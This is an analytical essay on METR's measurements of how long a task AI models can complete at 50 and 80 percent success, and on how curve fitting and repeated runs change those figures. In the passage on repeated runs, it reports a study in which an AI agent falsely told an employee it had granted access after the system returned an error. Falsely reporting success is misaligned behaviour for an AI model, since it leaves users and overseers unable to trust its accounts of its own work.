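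The 50% and 80% horizons grew at similar rates until early 2025, in line with METR's regressions, but the 80% horizon then grew more slowly. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to late November 2025, the record 50% horizon doubled every 119 days and the record 80% horizon every 245 days. By the end of that period, Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the longest 80% horizon.

The 80% record then made up much of the lost ground. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which METR added to its measurements on 4 February 2026, had an 80% horizon of roughly 55 minutes on TH1.1, and Opus 4.6 raised that only slightly, to just over an hour. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon took between 12 and 19 percent longer to double than the 50% horizon. That result depends on GPT-4's doubtful 80% figure of 37 seconds. If the true value was one minute, the doubling times based on first estimates become 133 days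 for the 50% horizon and 177 days for the 80% horizon, which is a third longer.

METR describes the two trends as "very similar". That is clearly right up to early 2025, and it is fair for the three years since GPT-4, because the difference over that period is small and uncertain. The description doesn't fit 2025 alone, at least if the estimates for individual models are taken at face value.

There are good reasons to doubt the unusually wide gaps between the 50% and 80% horizons of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR's interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on TH1 ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, so an ordinary fivefold gap would put the 50% horizon at 135 minutes, which is inside that interval. For Opus 4.6, five times the 80% horizon of 70 minutes is 5.8 hours, also inside its interval, which starts at 5.3 hours. Two models with wide gaps are stronger evidence than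 one, but not twice as strong, because both estimates rest on many of the same long tasks, and an unusually easy batch would widen both gaps.

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is sensitive to how the curve is fitted. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in METR's own use of regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted parameters from taking extreme values. Fixing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less. The fit for Opus 4.6 had been too shallow, and the correction lowered its published 50% horizon from 14.5 hours to about 12 and raised its 80% horizon from 63 minutes to about 70. Its ratio fell from nearly 14 to about 10, although no run changed from a pass to a fail.

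The raw results also show a gap, even without fitting a curve. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks in the set that should take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. A model with that record looks very strong at a low required success rate and much weaker at a high one. The count cannot show whether the gap is wider than it was for earlier models, which could hardly do such tasks at all.

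The evidence suggests that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has widened modestly since early 2025, though by how much is uncertain. The 80% horizon doubled about every 210 days over six years, and about every 155 to 160 days between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. Progress sped up at both success rates, so the evidence does not support the idea that AI has become more capable without becoming more reliable.

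The delay between the two horizons also turned out to be shorter than an early estimate. In 2025, Ord noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon was two doublings shorter than its 50 percent horizon, and reasoned that what AI could do with 50 percent success would be possible with 80 percent success 14 months later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 percent horizon was about an hour on both task sets, so his estimate implied an 80 percent horizon of about an hour in April 2026. Opus 4.6 passed an hour at 80 percent in early February of that year, less than a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Growth at 80 percent had sped up in the meantime, which shortened the delay even though the gap between the newest model's two horizons had become much wider.

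The slow growth at 80 percent in 2025 is more puzzling given the nearly flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found between about 2 and 30 minutes, where progress should be easier. The best 80% horizons were still rising through that range, while the best 50% horizons were already above it.

### How the doubling time itself has moved

Most published doubling times refer only to the 50% horizon, and they vary more with the period and the tasks than the two success rates have differed in METR's regressions. When METR released TH1.1 in January 2026, it compared the new set with the old one:

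| Period | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using TH1 values for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The identical figures for the whole period are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because the TH1 and TH1.1 trend lines share their early data. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on TH1.1 and reused their old horizons instead. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed different software to run, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend.

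Changing the tasks made recent progress look faster. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, usually because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat at. On the new set, the 50% horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different trend.

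Changing the tasks is supposed to mostly make the measured horizons longer or shorter, with little effect on how fast they grow. Here it changed the post-2023 doubling time by a fifth, about as much as the difference between the 50% and 80% doubling times since GPT-4. Comparing a 50% trend from one task set with an 80% trend from another could therefore create a false divergence or hide a real one.

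METR also changed the software in which it runs the models, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. This change mattered less. Three models that METR ran on the new tasks in both systems had nearly the same horizons in each, such as 116 and 119 minutes for o3.

Doubling times estimated from short periods are unstable. Using only models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 104 days in the first version of their paper and 143 days in the later version. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) used METR's horizons to estimate about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025, compared with about 210 historically. ryan_greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate, but without the very large jumps that some people had expected from bigger training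 runs.

Kwa and colleagues wrote the SWAA tasks partly because early estimates of the doubling time were unstable. METR's exploratory work covered only models from 2023 and 2024, and the doubling time was about six months for both years together but about three months for 2024 alone. They judged that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust. They wrote the SWAA tasks before looking at how any AI performed on them.

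Errors in the human times appear to matter less for the growth rate. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final estimates and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. That would make the long tasks look too short compared with the easy ones, and could change the doubling time as well.

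METR's doubling time across TH1.1 and TH2 is about 3.6 months (110 days), which falls between TH1.1's figures since 2023 and since 2024. This supports the view that growth is now much faster than the original paper's seven-month doubling time, but it doesn't suggest that growth has accelerated further, beyond the 89-day rate.

### Why TH1.1 stopped working above 16 hours

To estimate a 50% horizon well, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026, TH1.1 was running out of tasks hard enough for the second group. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon may lie beyond them, and METR can then estimate it only by relying on the assumed shape of the curve.

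The confidence intervals show how fast this happened. TH1.1 had more than twice as many long tasks as TH1, which lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Opus 4.6 undid this improvement within weeks. Cotra gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12, so the upper limit was 5.5 times the estimate. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, but still considered the result strong evidence of progress. In January Cotra had expected a horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026, but by March no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

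In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, to its time-horizon results. The same day, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon would mean little for models in that range, because the 50 percent horizon could be wrong by a large factor.

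This problem affects the 80% horizon less. For Opus 4.6 it was a little over an hour, a length at which TH1.1 has many tasks and people have completed most of them under timed conditions. As a set of tasks becomes too easy, the 80% horizon stays within the range of task lengths for longer. Results on the longest tasks still affect it somewhat, because METR reads it from the same curve and those results change the slope. The regularization mistake moved it by 11 percent, which is small compared with an interval that spans a factor of 12.

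### What TH2 added

TH2's longer tasks let METR observe failures again, but in the November 2026 update Kinniment and colleagues still describe capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

The update also included work that a program cannot easily check. In one task, AI models designed new tests of AI capabilities, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On tasks with automatic checks, progress continued to be exponential.

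Newsroom America links the contrast to how developers train their models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is less clearly defined. For the failed test designs, the choice between 50 and 80 percent makes no difference, since a model with no useful designs misses both. The result there depends on the pass criterion, particularly the requirement that a researcher find the work useful.

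## Reanalyses of the same runs with different curves

Part of the gap between 50% and 80% horizons comes from the curve METR fits to the results. This is why better results on long tasks can lower an AI's 80% horizon, as Thomas Kwa warns in METR's January notes.

Suppose, for example, that METR tests an AI on equal numbers of tasks lasting 15 minutes, one hour and four hours, and it passes 90, 50 and 10 percent of them, respectively. The logistic fit gives a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The next version does as well on the two shorter lengths but passes 30 percent of the four-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon rises to 85 minutes, but its 80% horizon falls to 22 minutes. The curve has to become shallower to fit the extra passes at four hours, so it now predicts 86 percent success on the 15-minute tasks, although the AI still passes 90 percent of them.

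Kwa would prefer a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, constrained so that success never rises as tasks get longer. METR had not used one because it wanted a method readers could easily understand and had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters. A spline would also be slow, since METR's analysis involves about 300,000 fits, mostly for the uncertainty ranges. Several people have since refitted METR's runs with splines and other curves.

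### A penalty that flattened every curve

The most detailed check from inside the organisation is METR's March 2026 note by Alexander Barry, which explains the regularization mistake. Instead of choosing the horizon $h$ and slope $\beta$ that made the results most probable, the old code maximised

$$10\,L(h,\beta) - \beta^2$$

where $L$ is the weighted log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits the passes and fails. The second term penalises steep curves, so every fitted curve came out slightly too shallow.

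Flattening the curve generally lowered 80% horizons, but it raised 50% horizons for strong models and lowered them for weak ones. This is probably because a flattened curve still has to match the overall number of passes, so it tilts around the lengths where most of the tasks are. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's 50% horizon, so the tilt moves that horizon toward longer tasks. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its 50% horizon, so the tilt moves it toward shorter tasks.

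Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models and raised those of weak models. It also raised the 80% horizons, though Barry notes that the change was larger for earlier models. Both trends should therefore have slowed a little.

### Failures on very short tasks

Occasional failures on easy tasks still flatten the corrected curves, because a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure at the 50% horizon.

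To measure the effect, Barry altered Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every run on tasks under 15 minutes. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, from 70 minutes to over two hours. The ratio between the two horizons fell from about 10 to a little over 4, close to the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier.

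Opus 4.6's failures on those short tasks matter to someone who wants near-perfect reliability. But as long as the model passes more than 80 percent of them, the failures provide little evidence about the task length at which its success rate drops to 80 percent, and the logistic curve still uses them to set that length.

Among the models Barry checked, only Opus 4.6 had a substantially lower 50% horizon after this change. It was the closest to the limit of TH1.1, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours. It had so few failures on long tasks that its results on short tasks had more influence on where its curve crossed 50 percent.

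### Curves that tolerate careless errors

Barry tried several ways to reduce the influence of these failures. Some curves approach 100% more slowly as tasks get shorter, or never reach it. Others use the logistic shape but minimise squared errors, so that a surprising failure adds at most four times as much to the total error as a failure at the 50% horizon. Barry also tried methods that assume no formula, such as averaging the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two in length.

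For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100 percent, narrowing the gap between them. For Opus 4.6, the estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon is thus more sensitive to the choice of curve, even though TH1.1 has far more tasks near that horizon (about an hour) than near the 50% horizon (about 12 hours).

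To compare the curves, Barry removed one family of similar tasks at a time, refitted each curve and used it to predict the AI models' results on the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models gave the best predictions. The ordinary logistic, the Weibull curve and a local regression did about equally well, so the data give little reason to choose between those three.

### What a shared slope implies

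A shared slope forces the two doubling times to be equal, so a chart that uses one cannot show whether the trends are parallel. The evidence comes from how well the curves predicted the missing results. Separate slopes should have predicted them better if newer models had much shallower curves.

Barry first tried moving each model's slope part of the way toward the average. Predictions improved the further the slopes moved, and were best when all models had the same slope. The differences between individual slopes, including the unusually shallow curve for Opus 4.6, therefore seem to be mostly noise.

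Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, repeated the comparison in more detail. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. They judged the predictions with 12 scores, three of which test the 80% horizon directly. Those three give a penalty of 0.8 points for each failure on a task shorter than the estimated 80% horizon and 0.2 points for each success on a longer one. At a length where the AI passes 80% of runs, the two expected penalties are equal, so an estimate at that length gets the best expected score. The shared slope did better on 11 of the 12 scores, including all three for the 80% horizon. The exception was one of the scores for the 50% horizon.

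Neither analysis tested a slope that drifts steadily with release date, the pattern that would make the trends diverge. A small drift could go unnoticed but would matter little. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles nine times in three years. For the 80% horizon to take 20 percent longer to double, $1/\beta$ would have to rise by 0.75, as it would if $\beta$ fell from 0.9 to 0.54. With a change that large, separate slopes ought to have had an advantage, though the noise in each estimate could hide some of it.

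### Errors in the human times

Every curve also treats the human times as exact, although they contain error. Barry estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where METR relied on a researcher's estimate instead, 80 percent of those estimates fall within a factor of four.

These errors widen the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If METR records a three-hour task as taking 30 minutes, an AI that fails it seems to have failed a short task, which flattens the curve and lowers the 80% horizon. Recording a short task as a long one has less effect on the 80% horizon. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times METR overestimated, so an AI that passes them gets credit for harder work than it did. This raises the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

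Barry tried two corrections. The simpler one treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15 percent. The other, called SIMEX, adds extra random errors to the human times, measures how the horizons change, and extrapolates backward to estimate the horizons with no errors in the human times.

The table shows the SIMEX results for Opus 4.6 on TH1.1. The uncorrected figures are calculated from the percentage changes Barry reports.

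| Curve | 50% before | 80% before | Ratio | 50% after | 80% after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 10 | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6.0 |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 h | 1 h 17 min | 8.8 | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min | 5.0 |
| Weibull | 11.2 h | 1 h 8 min | 9.9 | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min | 5.5 |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 h | 1 h 36 min | 5.2 | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 5.2 |

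The ratio depends heavily on the curve before the correction, but afterward it is between 5 and 6 with all four curves. The shared slope hardly changes, presumably because the records of all the other models largely determine it.

A ratio of 5 or 6 is still larger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 3.9, but the 3.9 needs correcting too. Barry found that errors in the human times lower the 80% horizons of all models, and that correcting them might raise those horizons by 20 percent. The errors hardly affected 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5. A 20 percent rise in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon would reduce its ratio to about 3.3. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons would still have widened over the year, but by only about half as many doublings as in METR's published horizons.

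These corrections are rough. When Barry added about as much error as the data already contain, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon rose by anywhere from 0 to 150%. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%.

### The influence of a few tasks

Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. About 15 percent of TH1.1 is public, including all five of its RE-Bench tasks. Leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10 percent for most models, but cuts it by 40 percent for Opus 4.6, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

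Nearly all of the difference comes from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, Opus 4.5 passed between 0 and 50 percent of runs, and Opus 4.6 passed between 86 and 100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at this kind of work, which is making a program or a trained model perform as well as possible. Even if he is right, a handful of long tasks can add several hours to a horizon.

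Leaving out the public tasks also lowers the 80% horizons of most recent models, whereas the alternative curves tend to raise them. For Opus 4.6, the logistic 80% horizon falls from 70 to about 51 minutes, and correcting for errors in the human times brings it back up to 61. With both changes, the four curves in the table give it a 50% horizon between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. Two of those estimates are just below the lower end of METR's published 95% interval, which Cotra reports as 5.3 hours.

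### A curve with a nearly flat stretch

Instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data. They used 228 tasks and 26 AIs, the last of them Claude Mythos Preview from spring 2026. In their simpler version, the odds that AI $j$ passes a task of length $t$ are given by

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

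Here $\alpha_j$ is the AI's ability and $\beta$ is a shared slope. The function $f$ is a spline that converts human time into difficulty. If $f$ were a straight line, this would be the logistic curve with a shared slope.

Every AI has the same $f$, which largely avoids Kwa's worry that there are too few tasks to fit extra parameters. Barry used a separate spline for each AI, and Nguyen and Fithian think this is probably why the splines did not improve the predictions.

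Their second version also estimates how hard each task is, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Moss modelled this kind of variation too. Both versions did better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 scores, at 50 percent and at 80 percent.

The spline is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Because of the flat stretch, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 takes much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the gain in accuracy came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of these AIs' new 50% horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

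For the strongest AIs, the spline and the shared-slope logistic are nearly identical. The flat stretch therefore changes the horizon estimates for 2023 and 2024 more than the latest ones. It also supports an 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 closer to the shared-slope figure of 96 minutes than to METR's 70 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's horizons match their rescaled ability scores $\alpha_j$ almost exactly, and more closely than they match Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons. METR's trend line may therefore track general ability, expressed in minutes, better than it tracks the length of task an AI can do. Ability isn't defined by a required success rate, so if it rises steadily, progress is equally steady whether someone needs 50 percent success or 80 percent.

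### How the flat stretch can separate the trends

The 50% and 80% horizons cross the flat stretch at different dates, so their trends can diverge for a while. The 50% horizon crosses first and moves ahead, and the 80% horizon catches up when it crosses later. This is an inference from Nguyen and Fithian's curve, and they do not draw it themselves.

Suppose difficulty rises at a quarter of its usual rate between 2 and 30 minutes, so that range adds about as much difficulty as one ordinary doubling of task length. Suppose also that $\beta$ is 1 and AI progresses by one ordinary doubling every four months.

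| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 min | 30 s | 4 |
| 4 | 30 min | 1 min | 30 |
| 8 | 1 h | 2 min | 30 |
| 12 | 2 h | 30 min | 4 |
| 16 | 4 h | 1 h | 4 |

In this example, progress is steady and the success curve keeps its shape when plotted against difficulty. But someone comparing the two horizons at month 4 would conclude that AI had become more capable but not more reliable. By month 12, both horizons have grown sixtyfold.

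The flat stretch could also contribute to the trouble with short tasks. If a 3-minute task is almost as hard for AI as a 25-minute one, an AI that sometimes fails the longer task will sometimes fail the shorter one too. A steep logistic curve would give those short-task failures a low probability, so an ordinary logistic fit would become flatter to account for them.

### Doubling times without a fixed formula

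*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) offers a way to check this pattern. It refits the results of 18 models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, with isotonic regression. This method fits each model separately and requires only that the success curve never rise with task length, so it assumes neither a flat stretch nor a shared slope.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
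|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.1 min | 49 s | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 8.5 min | 1.5 min | 5.7 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 46.5 min | 3 min | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 45.4 min | 2.4 min | 19 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 1 h | 6.1 min | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 58 min | 22 min | 2.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 h | 51 min | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.8 h | 1.1 h | 1.6 |
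| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3.7 h | 1.5 h | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6.2 h | 1.7 h | 3.6 |

The ratio rises and falls much as the inference predicts. The 50% horizon jumped from under 10 minutes to over 45 in the summer of 2024. The 80% horizon made a similar jump about half a year later, between o1 and o3. This is not independent confirmation, because Gulyas and Nguyen and Fithian both analysed METR's runs. A different set of tasks might have no flat stretch, or one somewhere else.

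Over the whole period, Gulyas finds doubling times of 130 days at 50% and 111 days at 80%. The logistic curve gives 121 days for both. In METR's horizons for GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon had appeared to grow more slowly, so which horizon grows faster depends on the curve and the models compared. But the 80% horizon grows rapidly in all of these estimates, doubling in less than half a year.

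The apparent slowdown at 80% in 2025 is much less certain. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the 80% doubling time is 322 days using METR's horizons on TH1 but about 133 days using Gulyas's, which is slightly shorter than Gulyas's 141 days at 50%. But a comparison from o3, which came after the flat stretch in the 80% horizon, to GPT-5.2 gives 242 days at 80% and 122 days at 50%. Because the slowdown depends on which models are compared, it is weak evidence that reliability was falling behind.

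The size of the gap is uncertain as well. Gulyas's ratios for 2025 run from 1.4 to 3.6, well below METR's. In Gulyas's tests, isotonic regression predicted better than the ordinary logistic, by 8 percent on one measure and 2 percent on another. It was not among the better methods when Barry held out whole task families, which is a harder test because the curve cannot be fitted to near-copies of the tasks it has to predict. The shared slope did best in that test, and its ratio of about 5 is probably the safest figure for current models.

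Both horizons of the best models are now beyond 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian's curve is close to straight up to the longest tasks in TH1.1. If the slope stays the same, the two horizons should grow at the same rate through that range. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising as regularly for tasks longer than 30 hours. If there is another flat stretch among tasks that take people days or weeks, the 50% horizon will reach it first and again grow faster than the other horizon.

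## Hard tasks or unreliable runs: what 80 percent refers to

A success curve shows the share of runs an AI passes at each task length, but not how the failures are distributed among the tasks. An AI that passes 80 percent of its runs on one-hour tasks may pass each task in 80 percent of runs, or it may pass 80 percent of the tasks every time and the rest never.

Two AIs can average 80 percent on the same ten one-hour tasks in different ways. One has an 80 percent chance of passing each task on each run, while the other always passes eight of the tasks and always fails the other two. METR's method would give both the same 80 percent horizon of one hour, provided they did equally well at other lengths. The logistic curve predicts one success rate for all tasks of the same length, so if those tasks have equal weight, the fit depends only on their average result.

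Running each task several times distinguishes the two AIs. With three runs per task, the erratic AI will probably solve all ten tasks at least once, while the all-or-nothing AI still solves eight. If a task counts only when all three runs pass, the erratic AI drops to about five and the all-or-nothing AI stays at eight. A user can test the all-or-nothing AI once on each task and then rely on it for the ones it solved. The erratic AI may fail a task it has just solved, but checking its work and trying again will usually succeed.

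### Evidence from repeated runs

METR describes its own results as "somewhere in between". On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of passing each task, all six runs would have had the same result on only 3 percent of the tasks, instead of about two thirds.

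"Every time" here means in every one of a handful of runs. An AI that passes a task 90 percent of the time has a 53 percent chance of passing it in six runs out of six, so some tasks in the third that were passed every time probably have a true success rate below 100 percent.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the AIs they studied. In 83 percent of pairings of an AI with a task, all runs had the same result, compared with about 60 percent predicted if runs were independent and the baseline curve were right. Even the predicted figure is high because most tasks are either very easy or very hard for a given AI. GPT-4 fails day-long tasks on every run, and recent AIs pass one-minute tasks on nearly every run, whether their results on other tasks vary from run to run or stay the same. Mixed results are easier to interpret, and they made up 17 percent of pairings instead of the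 predicted 40 percent or so.

A correlation coefficient, $\rho$, can show where an AI falls between the two extremes. Among tasks of the same length, it measures how well the result of one run at a task predicts the result of another run at that task. It is 0 for the erratic AI and 1 for the all-or-nothing AI. For GPT-5 on the tasks around its 50% horizon, $\rho$ is about 0.67 if it passed half its runs on the mixed third.

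With a correlation that high, repeating a task adds little to the estimate of a horizon. Six runs at one task carry about as much information as 1.4 runs at different tasks. METR's uncertainty ranges account for this because METR resamples whole tasks as well as runs, but it fits the curve as if runs were independent. In METR's March note, Barry tried a version with correlated runs but set $\rho$ at 0.1, well below what GPT-5's results imply. Nguyen and Fithian estimated a correlation from the data after allowing for some tasks being harder than others for every AI, so their estimate reflects only the tendency of a particular AI to get a particular task consistently right or wrong.

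### When several attempts count

Two pass criteria for repeated runs are common in tests of AI agents, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines both. An AI's pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs at a task passes. Its pass^k is the probability that all $k$ pass. Researchers first used pass@k to evaluate AI-written code, and pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark that simulates customer service. If $q_i$ is the chance of passing task $i$ on a single run, the averages over $n$ tasks are

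$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-(1-q_i)^k\big), \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{\,k}$$

With $k = 1$, both equal the ordinary success rate. For the ten-task example they give:

| Pass criterion | Erratic AI | All-or-nothing AI |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 80% | 80% |
| At least one of 3 passes | 99.2% | 80% |
| All 3 pass | 51.2% | 80% |
| At least one of 10 passes | almost 100% | 80% |
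| All 10 pass | 10.7% | 80% |

For a given average success rate, pass@k is highest and pass^k lowest when the AI has the same chance of passing every task, as the erratic AI does. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the rule that pass^k equals the single-run success rate raised to the power $k$ when runs are independent. This is right for one task, but applying it to a benchmark's average success rate underestimates pass^k unless the tasks are all equally hard for the AI.

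The same arithmetic converts GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes into horizons for six runs. The calculation for the erratic case uses GPT-5's logistic curve and assumes the curve describes every task equally well.

| Pass criterion | 80% horizon if GPT-5 were erratic | 80% horizon if GPT-5 were all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 25 min | 25 min |
| At least one of 6 passes | 9 h 42 min | 25 min |
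| All 6 pass | 2.5 min | 25 min |

GPT-5's actual results rule out a best-of-six horizon of 9 h 42 min at 80 percent. It passed at least once on only about two thirds of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, so that horizon is probably under two hours. Retrying helps, but far less than the success curve alone would lead one to expect.

If the slope of the success curve and the balance between erratic and all-or-nothing behaviour both stayed the same, counting several attempts would change a horizon's level but not its doubling time. If newer AIs became more consistent, their all-$k$ horizons would grow faster than their single-run horizons, and their best-of-$k$ horizons would grow more slowly.

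Best-of-$k$ horizons also assume that someone can tell which run passed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on office tasks. Of the failed runs, 81 percent looked finished because they ended cleanly after the AI had changed some record. In one of these runs, an employee asked for write access to an internal tool, the system returned an error, and the AI told the employee that it had updated the access. A person who accepted the first run that looked complete would often accept a failure.

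### Agent benchmarks with repeated runs

METR publishes horizons only for single runs. *Beyond pass@1* comes closest to a horizon for repeated runs. It sorts tasks into four groups by estimated human time and measures how pass^k falls from the short tasks to the very long ones. Other benchmarks from 2026 compare the criteria without using human time.

In the most detailed comparison, Li and colleagues ran 18 AIs 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and checked the resulting database. The table pairs AIs with similar single-run success rates.

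| AI | Success on a single run | Tasks never passed | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks always passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 222 | 215 | 70 |
| GLM-5.1 | 33.2% | 153 | 340 | 14 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same success rate on single runs, and a success curve would hardly distinguish them. Which one is better depends on whether a pass means succeeding at least once or every time. Kimi-K3 passed 94 percent of the tasks at least once, compared with 71 percent for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra passed 46 percent of them every time, compared with 13 percent for Kimi-K3.

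Neither AI matches either extreme. An AI with a 57 percent chance of passing each task would have almost no chance of passing any of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs, but Kimi-K3 did so on 68. Twenty runs per task also give stronger evidence of reliability than METR's six, because an AI with a 90 percent chance of passing a task has only a 12 percent chance of passing it all 20 times. With three runs, a common number in such benchmarks, it would look perfectly reliable 73 percent of the time.

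The gain in consistency looks more like a jump in one model, GPT-6 Astra, than a general trend among newer AIs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had mixed results on 76 percent of the tasks, GPT-5.4 on 66 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol on 71 percent and GPT-6 Astra on 25 percent. The figure was 81 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and 80 percent for its successor, Kimi-K3. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra, success on single runs fell by seven percentage points while the number of tasks passed on every run rose by 80 percent, so a trend line would fall between these two models if it were based on single runs and rise sharply if it were based on pass^20.

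Consistency also varies with the type of task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 and pass@3 were equal in one category, so it passed each task there either all three times or never. GLM-5.3-Flash was less consistent in that category than in another, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern. In a third category, 11 of 13 agents passed no task all three times.

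Some failures follow a pattern that a user could learn. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69 percent of runs on Li and colleagues' retail tasks but only 8 percent on their car insurance tasks. This breakdown is much more useful than the overall pass rate of one third, because a user could give the model the retail tasks and do the insurance tasks themselves.

*CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare administration, favours pass^3 because such work has to succeed on each case. That is a good reason to reject pass@3, but it doesn't fully support pass^3. A hospital handles three different cases more often than the same case three times. If it draws its cases from a large pool, an AI's chance of getting three different ones right is its single-run success rate cubed, or 51 percent for both AIs in the ten-task example. The all-or-nothing AI has an advantage only when the same task recurs, or when the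 hospital can tell in advance which cases the AI will fail.

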